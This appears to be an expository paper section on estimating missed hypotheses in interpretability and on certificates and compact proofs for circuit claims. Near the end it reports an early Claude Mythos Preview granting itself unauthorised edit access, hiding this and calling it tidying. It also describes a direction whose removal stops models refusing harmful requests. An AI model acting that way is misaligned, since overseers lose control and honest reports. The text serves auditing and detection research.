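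Suppose that 20 teams separately try to explain the same network, and each proposes one algorithm that passes the available tests. They come up with six different algorithms, which 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 teams found. The Good–Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next team will find a new one. It divides the number of algorithms found exactly once by the number of searches:

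$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{2}{20}=10\%$$

This works because two of the 20 teams found an algorithm that none of the other 19 found, and a new team is about as likely as any of the 20 to find something the others lack. The chance that the next team finds a new algorithm is therefore about 2 in 20.

The statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimator in 1984, now called Chao1, for the total number of species. It adds to the number observed an estimate of how many nobody has seen, which it gets from the number seen once, $f_1$, and the number seen twice, $f_2$:

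$$6+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=6+\frac{2^2}{2\times 1}=8$$

The formula follows from a simple model in which each algorithm turns up a Poisson-distributed number of times, with its own average $\lambda$. The chances that it turns up zero times, once and twice are $e^{-\lambda}$, $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and $\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}/2$. Adding these up over all the algorithms gives the expected numbers found zero times, once and twice, $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that $f_1^2\le 2f_0f_2$, so $f_0$, the number that nobody finds, is at least $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. The two are equal only if every algorithm is equally easy to find, so Chao1 tends to give too low a total when some are harder to find than others.

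With so few searches the estimates are very rough. Chao1 also tends to overestimate in small samples, and a common correction gives

$$6+\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}=6+\frac{2\times 1}{2\times 2}=6.5$$

The estimated number of missed algorithms is therefore either two or one half, depending on the formula. One team's result can also change the estimates. If one of the eight teams that found the most popular algorithm had instead found one of the two rare ones, Good–Turing would give 5% and the uncorrected Chao1 would give a total of 6.25 algorithms.

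It is tempting to extrapolate and ask what many more searches would find. Good and a colleague, Toulmin, published an estimator for this in 1956. If $t$ is the number of additional searches divided by the number so far, and $f_i$ is the number of algorithms found exactly $i$ times, the expected number of new algorithms is

$$t f_1-t^2f_2+t^3f_3-t^4f_4+\cdots$$

For 20 more searches, $t$ is 1 and the estimate is 2 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. For 40 more, $t$ is 2 and the estimate is 4 − 4 + 8 + 32 − 256 = −216, which is impossible, since a count can't be negative. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) explains that the terms alternate in sign, so they can give impossible values when extrapolated too far. Statisticians therefore use smoothed versions that reduce the weight of the later terms.

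### Applying the estimators to researchers' hypotheses

No published study appears to use these estimators on the hypotheses that interpretability researchers propose. The closest work is *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which uses a smoothed Good–Turing estimator to estimate how many theorems a language model can produce. It counts the theorems in the model's answers and uses the rare ones to estimate how many others have not yet appeared.

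Researchers could do the same for candidate algorithms by giving several teams, or several runs of an AI system, the same network and the same tests. Each would write down its candidate before seeing the others', and only candidates that passed the tests would count.

Existing publications can't replace such an experiment. Three papers proposed three accounts of the group-multiplication networks. Each account appeared once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that a fourth paper would propose a new one is 100%. But the later teams had read the earlier papers and wanted to improve on them. A team that rediscovered the matrix account would have had trouble publishing it, so the literature contains hardly any of the repeats that the estimate depends on.

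The teams would also have to agree on when two algorithms are the same. In the study of Alpaca, "Left Boundary" and "Left and Right Boundary" describe one algorithm at two levels of detail. If two teams found one version and a single team found the other, the judges would record either one algorithm found three times, or two algorithms, one found twice and the other once. Since the estimators depend almost entirely on the rare cases, a few such decisions could greatly change the result. The judges should therefore write their rule for matching algorithms before they see the candidates.

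### Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

Feature dictionaries provide far more data because researchers can repeat a search as many times as their computing resources allow. Each repeat uses a different seed, the number that determines the random values from which training starts.

Ecologists would compare two such searches with the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. Someone who wants to know how many fish live in a lake catches 100, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 80, of which 20 have a mark. A quarter of the second catch was marked, so she infers that the 100 marked fish were a quarter of the total, which makes 400. In general, if the two catches have $n_1$ and $n_2$ members and $m$ in common, the estimate is

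$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report the numbers needed to try this. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then matched each direction in one dictionary to a direction in the other and counted the two as shared if they were similar enough. Two dictionaries of 32,768 directions for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of them. Two dictionaries of 131,072 directions for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

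The Lincoln–Petersen estimator would put the total at about 78,000 features for Pythia and 437,000 for Llama. Paulo and Belrose don't make this calculation, and their other results show that these estimates would be badly wrong. The estimator assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. If that were true, each Pythia feature would have a 42% chance of appearing in any given dictionary, and only about 1% of the features in one dictionary would be missing from all of eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries and found that about 35% of the features in each were missing from the other eight.

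Features evidently differ greatly in how easy they are to find. The features that all nine dictionaries shared were the most frequently active, while the least active ones tended to appear in only one dictionary. The shared features make the overlap large, so Lincoln–Petersen underestimates the total. But a feature that appears only once isn't necessarily noise. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other dictionary had nothing close to it.

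The Good–Turing approach works better because it doesn't assume that all features are equally easy to find. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) extends it to searches that each find many items. To estimate how many new items the next search will find, one divides the number of items found in only one search by the number of searches. Each Pythia dictionary has about 11,500 features that the other eight lack, or about 103,000 in all, so a tenth dictionary should add about 11,500 more. Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of unique features falls slowly as the number of dictionaries grows, and seems to level off above zero. If so, new dictionaries would keep adding features indefinitely, and there would be no finite total to estimate.

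Gerasimov and colleagues extended the comparison to 96 dictionaries for GPT-2. On average, a feature from one dictionary reappeared in 75% of the others, but the rate varied widely. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

Lincoln–Petersen, applied to the average of 75%, would give a total of about 21,800 features. But each dictionary contains about 1,600 of the features that hardly ever reappear. If a dictionary contains no more than 5% of such features, there must be at least 32,000 of them, which is more than the estimated total.

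That figure doesn't mean that GPT-2 uses 32,000 obscure concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although the features changed from one dictionary to the next, the region of activation space they jointly covered stayed much the same. They reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries nearly always recovered the other 80, but directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each dictionary found the plane but divided it up differently. Counting each division as a new feature therefore overestimates how many features remain to be found.

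The features that seldom reappear also have less effect on the reconstruction. Removing some of them hardly changed it, whereas removing a quarter as many stable features damaged it much more. Descriptions of the unstable features often mention only spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while those of stable features more often mention phrases or grammatical roles. Agreement between seeds is therefore a useful check. When the researchers trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, although many still received descriptions that scored well.

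How much dictionaries agree depends heavily on how researchers train them. The table compares four types of sparse autoencoder that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on the same layer of GPT-2, each using about 60 directions at a time.

| Type of autoencoder | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of other dictionaries | Features in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
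| HierarchicalTopK | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The ReLU dictionaries show high agreement but leave the largest remainder. The ReLU penalty narrows the search, which makes the results more consistent without making them more complete. Someone who had used only this type would wrongly conclude from that agreement that almost nothing was left to find, so researchers should look at agreement and the remainder together.

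### Whether there is a fixed number to count

Leask and colleagues doubt that the number of features in a network is independent of the size of the dictionary used to find them. They tested whether dictionaries of different sizes approach one complete list of basic features, and found that a larger dictionary adds new features but also combines old ones.

They illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only one. Training penalises using many features at once, so it favours the larger dictionary. Neither six nor nine is a better count of what the network contains.

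The same thing happens in GPT-2. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions from a dictionary of 49,152 features, to see whether each could be built from a few simpler directions. A feature for Albert Einstein split into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The simpler directions accounted for 55% of the variation among the features, leaving 45% unexplained. They also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary with about as many features as there were simpler directions.

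An estimate of the number of missing features makes sense only for a given size and type of dictionary. Estimating the number of missing algorithms may pose a similar problem, because researchers can describe the same computation in more or less detail. They can still make an estimate without a complete list of algorithms if they fix the level of detail, the tests an algorithm must pass and the type of search, then ask how many algorithms the search would find that pass those tests.

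### Searches that miss the same things

The estimators predict only what researchers would find if they continued to search in the same way, so they leave out any hypothesis that this way of searching could never find. An ecologist who sets traps only on the ground may estimate from her counts that she has caught nearly every species in the forest, even though she has never caught one that lives in the trees.

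A thousand sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds would still describe the circular representation of weekdays with separate directions. Similarly, 20 interpretability teams with the same training may agree closely because they overlook the same hypotheses. Good–Turing would then correctly give a low chance that another team with that training proposes a new hypothesis, but the estimate might not hold for a team trained differently.

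Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, measured how serious this problem is for language models, which researchers increasingly use to propose hypotheses. The team gave models tasks for which it had already listed every hypothesis that fits the observations. In one, a model is told which parts of a system respond when others are disturbed, and must propose causal diagrams that would produce those responses. In another, it sees a pile of blocks from above and must propose arrangements that would look that way. In a third, it must propose logical formulas that link two parents' traits to their offspring's.

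The researchers recorded what share of a model's proposals were valid and what share of the valid hypotheses it found, which they call the recovery rate. On small problems the best models found almost everything. On larger ones, with 160 possible diagrams and 125 possible arrangements of blocks, all of their proposals were still valid but they missed a good part of the list:

| Model | Valid proposals | Diagrams found (of 160) | Block arrangements found (of 125) |
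|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 72% | 65% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 58% | 79% |

The logical formulas were harder. In the hardest setting, GPT-5 had the highest recovery rate of the seven models tested, at 48%, and only 65% of its proposals were valid.

Asking the models for three times as many formulas hardly helped. Claude Opus 4's recovery rate rose by about two percentage points, but GPT-4o's fell slightly and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by about ten. Chen, Lin and colleagues explain this with a calculation. If a model proposes a certain hypothesis with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it has done so at least once after $N$ proposals is $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, the model needs about 700 proposals to have an even chance of producing the hypothesis, and if $p$ is zero, it will never produce it.

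Some hypotheses did seem to be out of reach in this way. In one experiment, the researchers grouped the valid formulas by number of logical operations, and their percentages imply that 49 had at most three operations and 29 had more. GPT-5 found 30 of the 49 simple formulas. None of the seven models found any of the 29 complex ones, so using models from several companies did not fill this gap. Any estimate based on the overlap between the models' lists would cover only the 49 simple formulas, because no model listed the other 29.

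A change of method found some of them. When the researchers asked for formulas with a specified number of operations, Grok 4 found five of the 29, and three other models found one each. GPT-5, one of these three, found seven fewer simple formulas because it used some of its proposals on complex ones. For interpretability, this suggests that a team would learn more from a few searches with different methods or instructions than from repeating the same search many times.

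### Data and networks with known answers

Estimates of this kind need checking against cases where the truth is known. Korznikov and colleagues did this for feature dictionaries, using artificial activations. They created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and produced each set of activations by adding about 20 of them together. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder, giving each the advantage of the correct number of directions (3,200) and the correct number active at a time.

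In the simpler version, all the features occurred equally often. One type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost nothing, and one of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only three of the 3,200 features. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7% to 9%, finding the common features and missing nearly all the rare ones.

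A dictionary that recovered 43% of the features and one that recovered 7% both left 29% of the variance unexplained, so unexplained variance can be a misleading measure of how complete a dictionary is.

Researchers cannot reliably use such results to correct their counts, for example by dividing the number of features TopK finds in a real model by 0.43. TopK's recovery rate fell from 99.9% to 43% when the researchers changed only how often each feature occurs, and nobody knows the corresponding frequencies in a language model. The artificial data also consist of sums of separate directions, as a sparse autoencoder requires, while real activations include shapes such as the weekday circle. The results are still useful as a warning, because a method that fails when all its assumptions hold is hard to trust on data where they may not, though success on the artificial data would not show that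 the method works on real activations.

Researchers can run similar tests on whole networks. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The experimenter who writes the program knows exactly which algorithm the network runs and can check whether other people's methods find it. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, because each variable has its own place. InterpBench, a collection of test networks, is meant to be more realistic. Its networks were trained with gradient descent, but they were rewarded for responding to interchange interventions as a chosen algorithm predicts. Their weights are therefore more like those of ordinary trained networks, and the algorithm is still known.

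Such networks could be used to test the ecological estimators. One could give a network to 20 teams who don't know its program, collect the algorithms they propose, and compute the Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates. If the estimates suggested that the teams had missed almost nothing, but the real program was not among their proposals, researchers would know not to trust a similar result on a network whose algorithm nobody knows. Finding out how often this happens would take many networks, because each one yields only a success or a failure. Developers apply the same idea to safety when they train models with a hidden objective and ask auditors to find it.

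The test networks are much smaller than language models, and they run only algorithms that a person could write down. Such a test can reveal that a team missed an idea someone else had already had, but it can't show how often training produces algorithms nobody would think of.

Networks that learned their own methods would make a harder test. Researchers could take the network that uses a Fourier-based method for modular addition, give it to people who have never read about it, and see how many work out the method. Language models would be poor subjects for this test because they were probably trained on the papers that explain the method. Testing them would require a new network each time, and somebody would first have to find out how it works.

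## Claims that can be settled without listing every hypothesis

Estimates of how many algorithms a search has missed are rough, but some claims about a network don't depend on them. For example, researchers can settle whether a group-multiplication network answers correctly by running it on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The result holds even if the network uses an algorithm nobody has thought of.

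When there are too many inputs to try, or when a claim concerns the inside of the network, researchers can sometimes define a class of mechanisms mathematically and test the claim against every member at once. They don't have to think of each member, because they can calculate which one is hardest to rule out. Perrin similarly rejected all external causes of Brownian motion without listing them.

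### The nearest mechanism that makes a claim false

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a general theory. (This is a different team from He, Wang and colleagues, who studied how training shapes the group networks.) He, Wu and colleagues consider claims that some quantity, such as the share of interventions that work, is above a limit. A certificate is a rule for when an experimenter may stop and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability that she ever asserts it must be at most α, often 5%, whatever the true mechanism is and however long she continues.

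Suppose a researcher claims that swapping the activations of two particular attention heads makes the model give the source input's answer more than 90% of the time. The mechanisms in her class have success rates from 0% to 100%, and the claim is false for every rate up to 90%. After each swap, she calculates the probability of her results so far, averaged over all possible success rates, and the highest probability that any rate up to 90% gives those results. She asserts the claim once the first probability is at least 20 times the second (1/α for α = 0.05).

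If 98 of her first 100 swaps work, the ratio is about 6, so she has to continue. If 147 of 150 work, it is about 64 and she can stop. If the true rate is 90% or lower, there is at most a 5% chance that the ratio will ever reach 20.

How long this takes depends on the information distance between the true mechanism θ and the nearest mechanism that makes the claim false:

$$D^*(\theta)=\max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'\in H}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

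Here $H$ is the set of mechanisms for which the claim is false, each $a$ is an intervention the experimenter can carry out, $w_a$ is the share of her trials that use it, and $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of its possible results under θ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the average evidence a trial provides for θ over θ′. The formula finds the mechanism in $H$ that is hardest to distinguish from the true one when the experimenter divides her trials in the best way.

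He and colleagues prove that a certificate that is sure to establish a true claim eventually needs on average at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*(\theta)}$$

trials. They also prove that, for very small α, an experimenter can get close to this minimum without knowing anything about the mechanism beforehand.

In the example, if the true success rate is 95%, the information distance is about 0.017 and the researcher needs at least 180 swaps on average. If the rate is 91%, the distance is about 0.0006 and she needs at least 5,200. Halving a small gap between the true rate and the limit roughly quadruples this minimum.

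If the true rate is exactly 90%, the distance is zero. In general, the distance is zero when a mechanism that makes the claim false produces the same results as the true one, or when such mechanisms come arbitrarily close. A certificate is allowed to assert the claim at most 5% of the time when the claim is false. Since the results look the same under the true mechanism, the certificate can't assert the claim more often there either, even with more trials of the same kind.

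He and colleagues give an exact example with two systems of four units. In one, every unit reads the other three, and in the other, the units form a chain in which each copies the one before. In both systems, whatever the starting state, the output matches the input from two steps earlier about 58% of the time. But the systems differ in integrated information, a quantity used in one theory of consciousness that roughly measures how much a system loses when it is cut into parts in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the first system and zero for the chain. An experimenter who sets only the input and reads only the output after two steps can never establish that the first system's value is above zero. If she also records one internal unit, she can distinguish the systems with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

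Recording most of a system may not be enough to determine the value. When the team left one of four units unrecorded, mechanisms with values from 0 to 1.13 bits produced identical data. The maximum for four units is 1.21 bits.

### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

The team then applied the theory to circuits. They call a set of components sufficient if swapping its activations makes the network give the source input's answer more often than some threshold, such as 90% of the time. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest sufficient set. The rest of the network keeps running during this test, so the set doesn't have to do the task by itself, as it would under the other standard.

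In one study, researchers trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd. Each network had only six internal units, so the researchers could test every possible set of units on all 512 combinations of inputs. At the 90% threshold, the circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Nobody could have learned these sizes from the networks' answers, because all 30 networks reached 100% accuracy.

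They found similar differences among six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The task was again indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name. OpenAI's original model needed three attention heads, while the five others, which differ from each other only in their random seed, needed two. In each of those five, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the threshold. For five of the six models, the table shows how much work it took to establish that a circuit of this size or smaller is sufficient.

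| Model | Circuit size | How often swapping that circuit works | Median number of interventions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3 heads | 90.5% | 93,916 |
| Seed 343 | 2 heads | 90.5% | 72,728 |
| Seed 49 | 2 heads | 90.7% | 43,756 |
| Seed 777 | 2 heads | 95.6% | 656 |
| Seed 81 | 2 heads | 97.5% | 391 |

The work required depends on how far the best circuit is above the threshold. Two heads are enough for the models with seeds 343 and 81, but establishing this takes nearly 200 times as much work for seed 343. A small change to the seed 343 model could also raise its circuit size to three, as happened to a sixth model during training. With a 95% threshold, the sixth model's circuit size went from two to three and back to two in the second half of training, while its accuracy stayed above 98%. Circuit size therefore depends partly on the threshold, and a change in it need not mean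 that the model has started to work differently.

### One witness, or every smaller circuit

He and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks: indirect object identification, naming a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. They audited 16 of the possible combinations of model and task. For each one, an automated search proposed small sets of heads. Before collecting the evidence that counted, the researchers wrote down which claims they would test and how many interventions they expected each claim to need.

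Each of these claims had the form "some circuit of at most k heads is sufficient". Such a claim is existential, meaning it is true if at least one such circuit exists. Researchers can establish it with a single example, called a witness. Other sufficient circuits don't make it false, even if nobody has thought of them.

The researchers can also use any method to find the witness, even a biased or badly designed search, because they count only the evidence they collect after the search has proposed a set. One of several bad proposals could still pass by luck, so they divide the 5% error allowance among the proposals, giving half to the first, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and so on. A claim may cover up to 10²⁶ possible sets of heads, but the strictness of the test depends only on how early the witness appears among the proposals.

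The team certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The three failures were all in the smallest model at a threshold of 98%, where the sets they tested the most worked only 98.0% to 98.1% of the time. The team had also predicted a range for the number of interventions each claim would need. These ranges were meant to contain the true number 80% of the time, and they did so for 89% of the certified claims. On a separate sample of prompts, every certified circuit was above its threshold.

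The 220 results overlap because, for each threshold, the team tested a claim about k heads and another about k + 1, and the second follows from the first. They still show that researchers can get reliable answers to such questions in fairly large models and predict how much work it will take. The usual practice of measuring success rates on a batch of prompts and drawing conclusions directly from them is much less reliable. When the best circuit in the GPT-2 models was half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice led to false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

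To show that a circuit is the smallest, researchers must also establish that no smaller one is sufficient. This claim is universal, and a single counterexample would make it false, so they have to rule out every smaller set. The minimum cost is the sum of the costs of ruling out each one:

$$\sum_{S}\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_S,\tau)}$$

Here $S$ runs over all the smaller sets, $\mu_S$ is the share of swaps that work for the set $S$, $\tau$ is the threshold, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two success rates.

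Most sets take only a few prompts to rule out because swapping them hardly ever works. If a set worked at least 90% of the time, it would fail on two random prompts at most 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to discard it. The researchers don't need to make the tests stricter to account for the number of sets. If the claim is false, some set is sufficient, and they can wrongly assert the claim only by mistakenly discarding that set, which happens at most 5% of the time.

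Ruling out every individual head in a model at the 90% threshold still took between 672 and 2,560 interventions, and ruling out every pair took between 110,000 and 330,000. The team certified all 118 universal claims it tested, which established the exact circuit size in six of the 16 combinations. For example, naming capitals takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but exactly three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions. The largest of these models has 576 heads, which form 165,600 pairs and about 31.7 million triples. Ruling out the triples, at two interventions each, would take more than 63 million interventions.

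A universal claim, such as that no smaller circuit does the same job, requires a complete list of smaller circuits, which researchers can generate mechanically. Stanford objects that such lists depend on background theories, but this objection has little force here because people built the model and know how many heads it has. But nobody has a comparable list of the algorithms that the heads could be running.

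The same method works for mechanisms other than circuits of attention heads. In five of the models, the team certified that there is a single direction whose removal from the activations makes the model refuse fewer than 10% of harmful requests. This took between 120 and 200 interventions per model. Without that direction, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65% to 91% before. The team counted an answer as a refusal if its opening words included a standard phrase such as "I cannot". They write that refusal depends on one direction, but they certified only that at least one direction has this effect. Removing a different direction might also stop refusals, and the result doesn't show how the model recognises a harmful request.

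### Turning an explanation into a proof

The certificates above rely on random samples of interventions. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least some number $b$:

$$b\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{(\ell,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(\ell,M(t))\big]$$

Here $t$ is an input, $\ell$ is the right answer, $M(t)$ is the network's answer, and $f$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the network's average accuracy on inputs drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

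The proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates a number from a network's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network with the same architecture, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The proof is therefore valid even if the explanation that inspired it is wrong.

Researchers can prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without knowing what every part of the network does. In a compact proof, they use their explanation of the network to simplify the calculation and assume that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. This takes much less calculation than running the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time if there are many inputs. It also gives a more useful bound than the trivial one, that accuracy is at least zero, which requires no calculation.

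If an explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, researchers must either assume the worst about the missing part and get a weak bound, or check that part by direct calculation and get a long proof.

Gross and colleagues tested the method on small transformers that receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They trained 151 of these, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They found that the networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

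They then wrote 102 different proofs, which use this explanation to different degrees. The table gives three of them.

| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | Nothing | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Cubic | How the network divides into separate paths, and that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 95.3% | about 34 million |
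| Sub-cubic | Also that attention rises with a number's size and depends little on the last number | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The cubic proof saves work by checking only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence 5, 9, 3, 7, it checks sequences made of 9, 7 and 5 and sequences made of 9, 7 and 3. If the network gets all of those right, it must also get the original right, because attention produces a weighted average, and a mixture of 5 and 3 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone.

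The shorter proof gives a weaker bound because its assumptions about attention are only approximately true. In networks where these assumptions were more accurate, proofs of the same length usually gave better bounds. But the bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one trick for estimating the sum of two quantities, a proof of about the same length as the sub-cubic one guaranteed only 34.9%, even though it used the same explanation.

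### Proofs about the group-multiplication networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used compact proofs to compare the coset account of group multiplication with their own account based on sets of vectors. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of shuffles, it calculates a lower limit on how far this network scores the right answer above any wrong one, and an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. If the lower limit is larger than the upper limit, the real network must also be right. The proven accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds.

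On 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards, the results were as follows:

- Trying every pair took 2.20 seconds per network on average and gave the exact accuracy, which was 100% on average.
- The vector-set account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average of 50.4%. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others.
- The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. It leaves so much open about the numbers that neurons add together that the worst case is always a wrong answer.

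The researchers looked again inside the networks where the vector-set account had failed. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all neurons in a circuit varied between them, and in others, some neurons the account requires were missing. Among the 55% of networks with neither problem, the account guaranteed an average of 91.7%. That average is somewhat inflated, because the researchers looked for these problems in the networks where their proof had failed.

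A weak bound can therefore suggest that a hypothesis is missing, which ordinary accuracy tests don't do. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues warn that a weak bound is not strong evidence against an explanation. Someone has to translate the explanation into a program, and the program may make more pessimistic assumptions than necessary. The coset account makes correct observations about individual neurons but still gets a bound of zero.

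A strong bound is good evidence for an explanation, because the idealised network must then behave very much like the real one. Causal interventions gave only weak support to the coset account, but they can provide strong evidence against an explanation, so the two methods complement each other.

### Proofs for larger networks

The main obstacle to compact proofs for larger networks is that errors accumulate. In the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, calculating attention involves multiplying four matrices. A simple pattern approximated the product very well. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors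 cancel out in practice. If so, researchers could understand a network's algorithm well and still be unable to write a compact proof. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about typical errors, which would no longer cover the worst case for the unexplained parts.

The networks in these studies are also very small. The transformers that find the largest number have one layer and no neurons of the usual kind, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about them. Researchers have since extended the method to modular addition. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues credit Yip and colleagues with a proof for that task in which the computation required grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

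In 2025, discussion of compact proofs was mostly about the method's value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared ways to judge explanations in interpretability and concluded that compact proofs are promising because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. They also note that one can apply the method to an explanation from any source.

According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the key bottleneck is that someone must write a proof by hand for each network and task. The paper outlines how researchers could in principle automate part of this work by building the proof from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns features that can span several layers. The proof becomes less accurate when several features act on the same neuron, so the researchers propose this loss of accuracy as a measure of how much the features interact.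 A feature dictionary would replace a person's description of the algorithm, so the proof would allow for the worst case in whatever the dictionary missed.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses software that can prove statements about a neural network for every input in a continuous region, rather than for a sample. The researchers search for circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout such a region, even when the activations outside the circuit take any value in a given range. Their circuits for several image models had much stronger guarantees than those from standard methods, but the guarantees cover only the region that the researchers choose.

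### What researchers still have to choose

These methods remove the need to think of every rival hypothesis only within a defined class of mechanisms. He and colleagues certify that no pair of attention heads is sufficient, but they consider only heads at the last word of the prompt. Two neurons, or a direction that runs through several heads, might still be sufficient. In their study of integrated information, the recording design that was most precise when the assumed class was correct was also the worst at detecting that the class was wrong. A researcher who chooses an experiment only for its precision may therefore make it harder to discover that the real mechanism is outside the class.

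The researcher must also choose the inputs. For indirect object identification, the team's prompts came from 12 templates and 149 names, so the certificates cover only prompts like these. Even among those, a success rate of more than 90% means the network could work differently on up to a tenth. The guarantee of 95.3% for the networks that find the largest number leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs uncovered, though the networks get most of those right. Certifying behaviour on rare inputs by sampling takes many trials. By the formula for the minimum number, it takes about three million to establish that a network makes mistakes on fewer than one input in a million, even if it never makes any.

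Unconceived alternatives can still be a problem when researchers choose which property to certify, because they can't test for a property that nobody has considered. Two networks can also share a property without running the same algorithm. For example, running a group-multiplication network on every possible pair of inputs proves its accuracy, but it can't show whether the network multiplies matrices or uses cosets.

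Even a tight compact proof doesn't establish that its explanation is the only correct one. The network that adds three numbers matches two algorithms exactly, so a researcher could base a proof on either and get a perfect bound. To decide between two algorithms, researchers first need to find a measurable property that differs between them.

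## What an incomplete list of hypotheses means for safety assurance

Developers and regulators want to know whether an AI system contains a mechanism that would make it do serious harm. A researcher can show that it does by describing one such mechanism and confirming by intervention that it works as she thinks, even if she has overlooked many other hypotheses. To show that the system has no harmful mechanisms, she would have to rule out all of them, including those nobody has described. Researchers can list every possible circuit of attention heads in a model, but they can't list every way the model could be dangerous.

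Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) describes a case in which researchers detected concealment, which is easier than ruling it out. An early version of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview inserted code into a file to give itself permission to edit something it should not have had access to. It then covered its tracks and described this as tidying. Researchers found that internal representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and a tool that translates activations into words produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for that step. This is good evidence that the model was hiding something on that occasion. If these representations had been inactive, that would have been much weaker evidence of honesty, because the model might also represent concealment in some other way.

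A made-up example shows how much an audit that finds nothing should lower the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that auditors have thought of half of the kinds it could have, weighted by how likely each is. Their tool finds 90% of the objectives of those kinds, none of the others, and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden objective falls from 10% to 5.8%. A tool that found every objective of those kinds would reduce it only to 5.3%. If the auditors kept the original tool but had thought of nine tenths of the kinds, finding nothing would reduce it to 2.1%.

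### Defeaters and residual doubt

Engineers in other industries have long had to argue that a system is safe without being able to test every situation. They write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Reviewers then look for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

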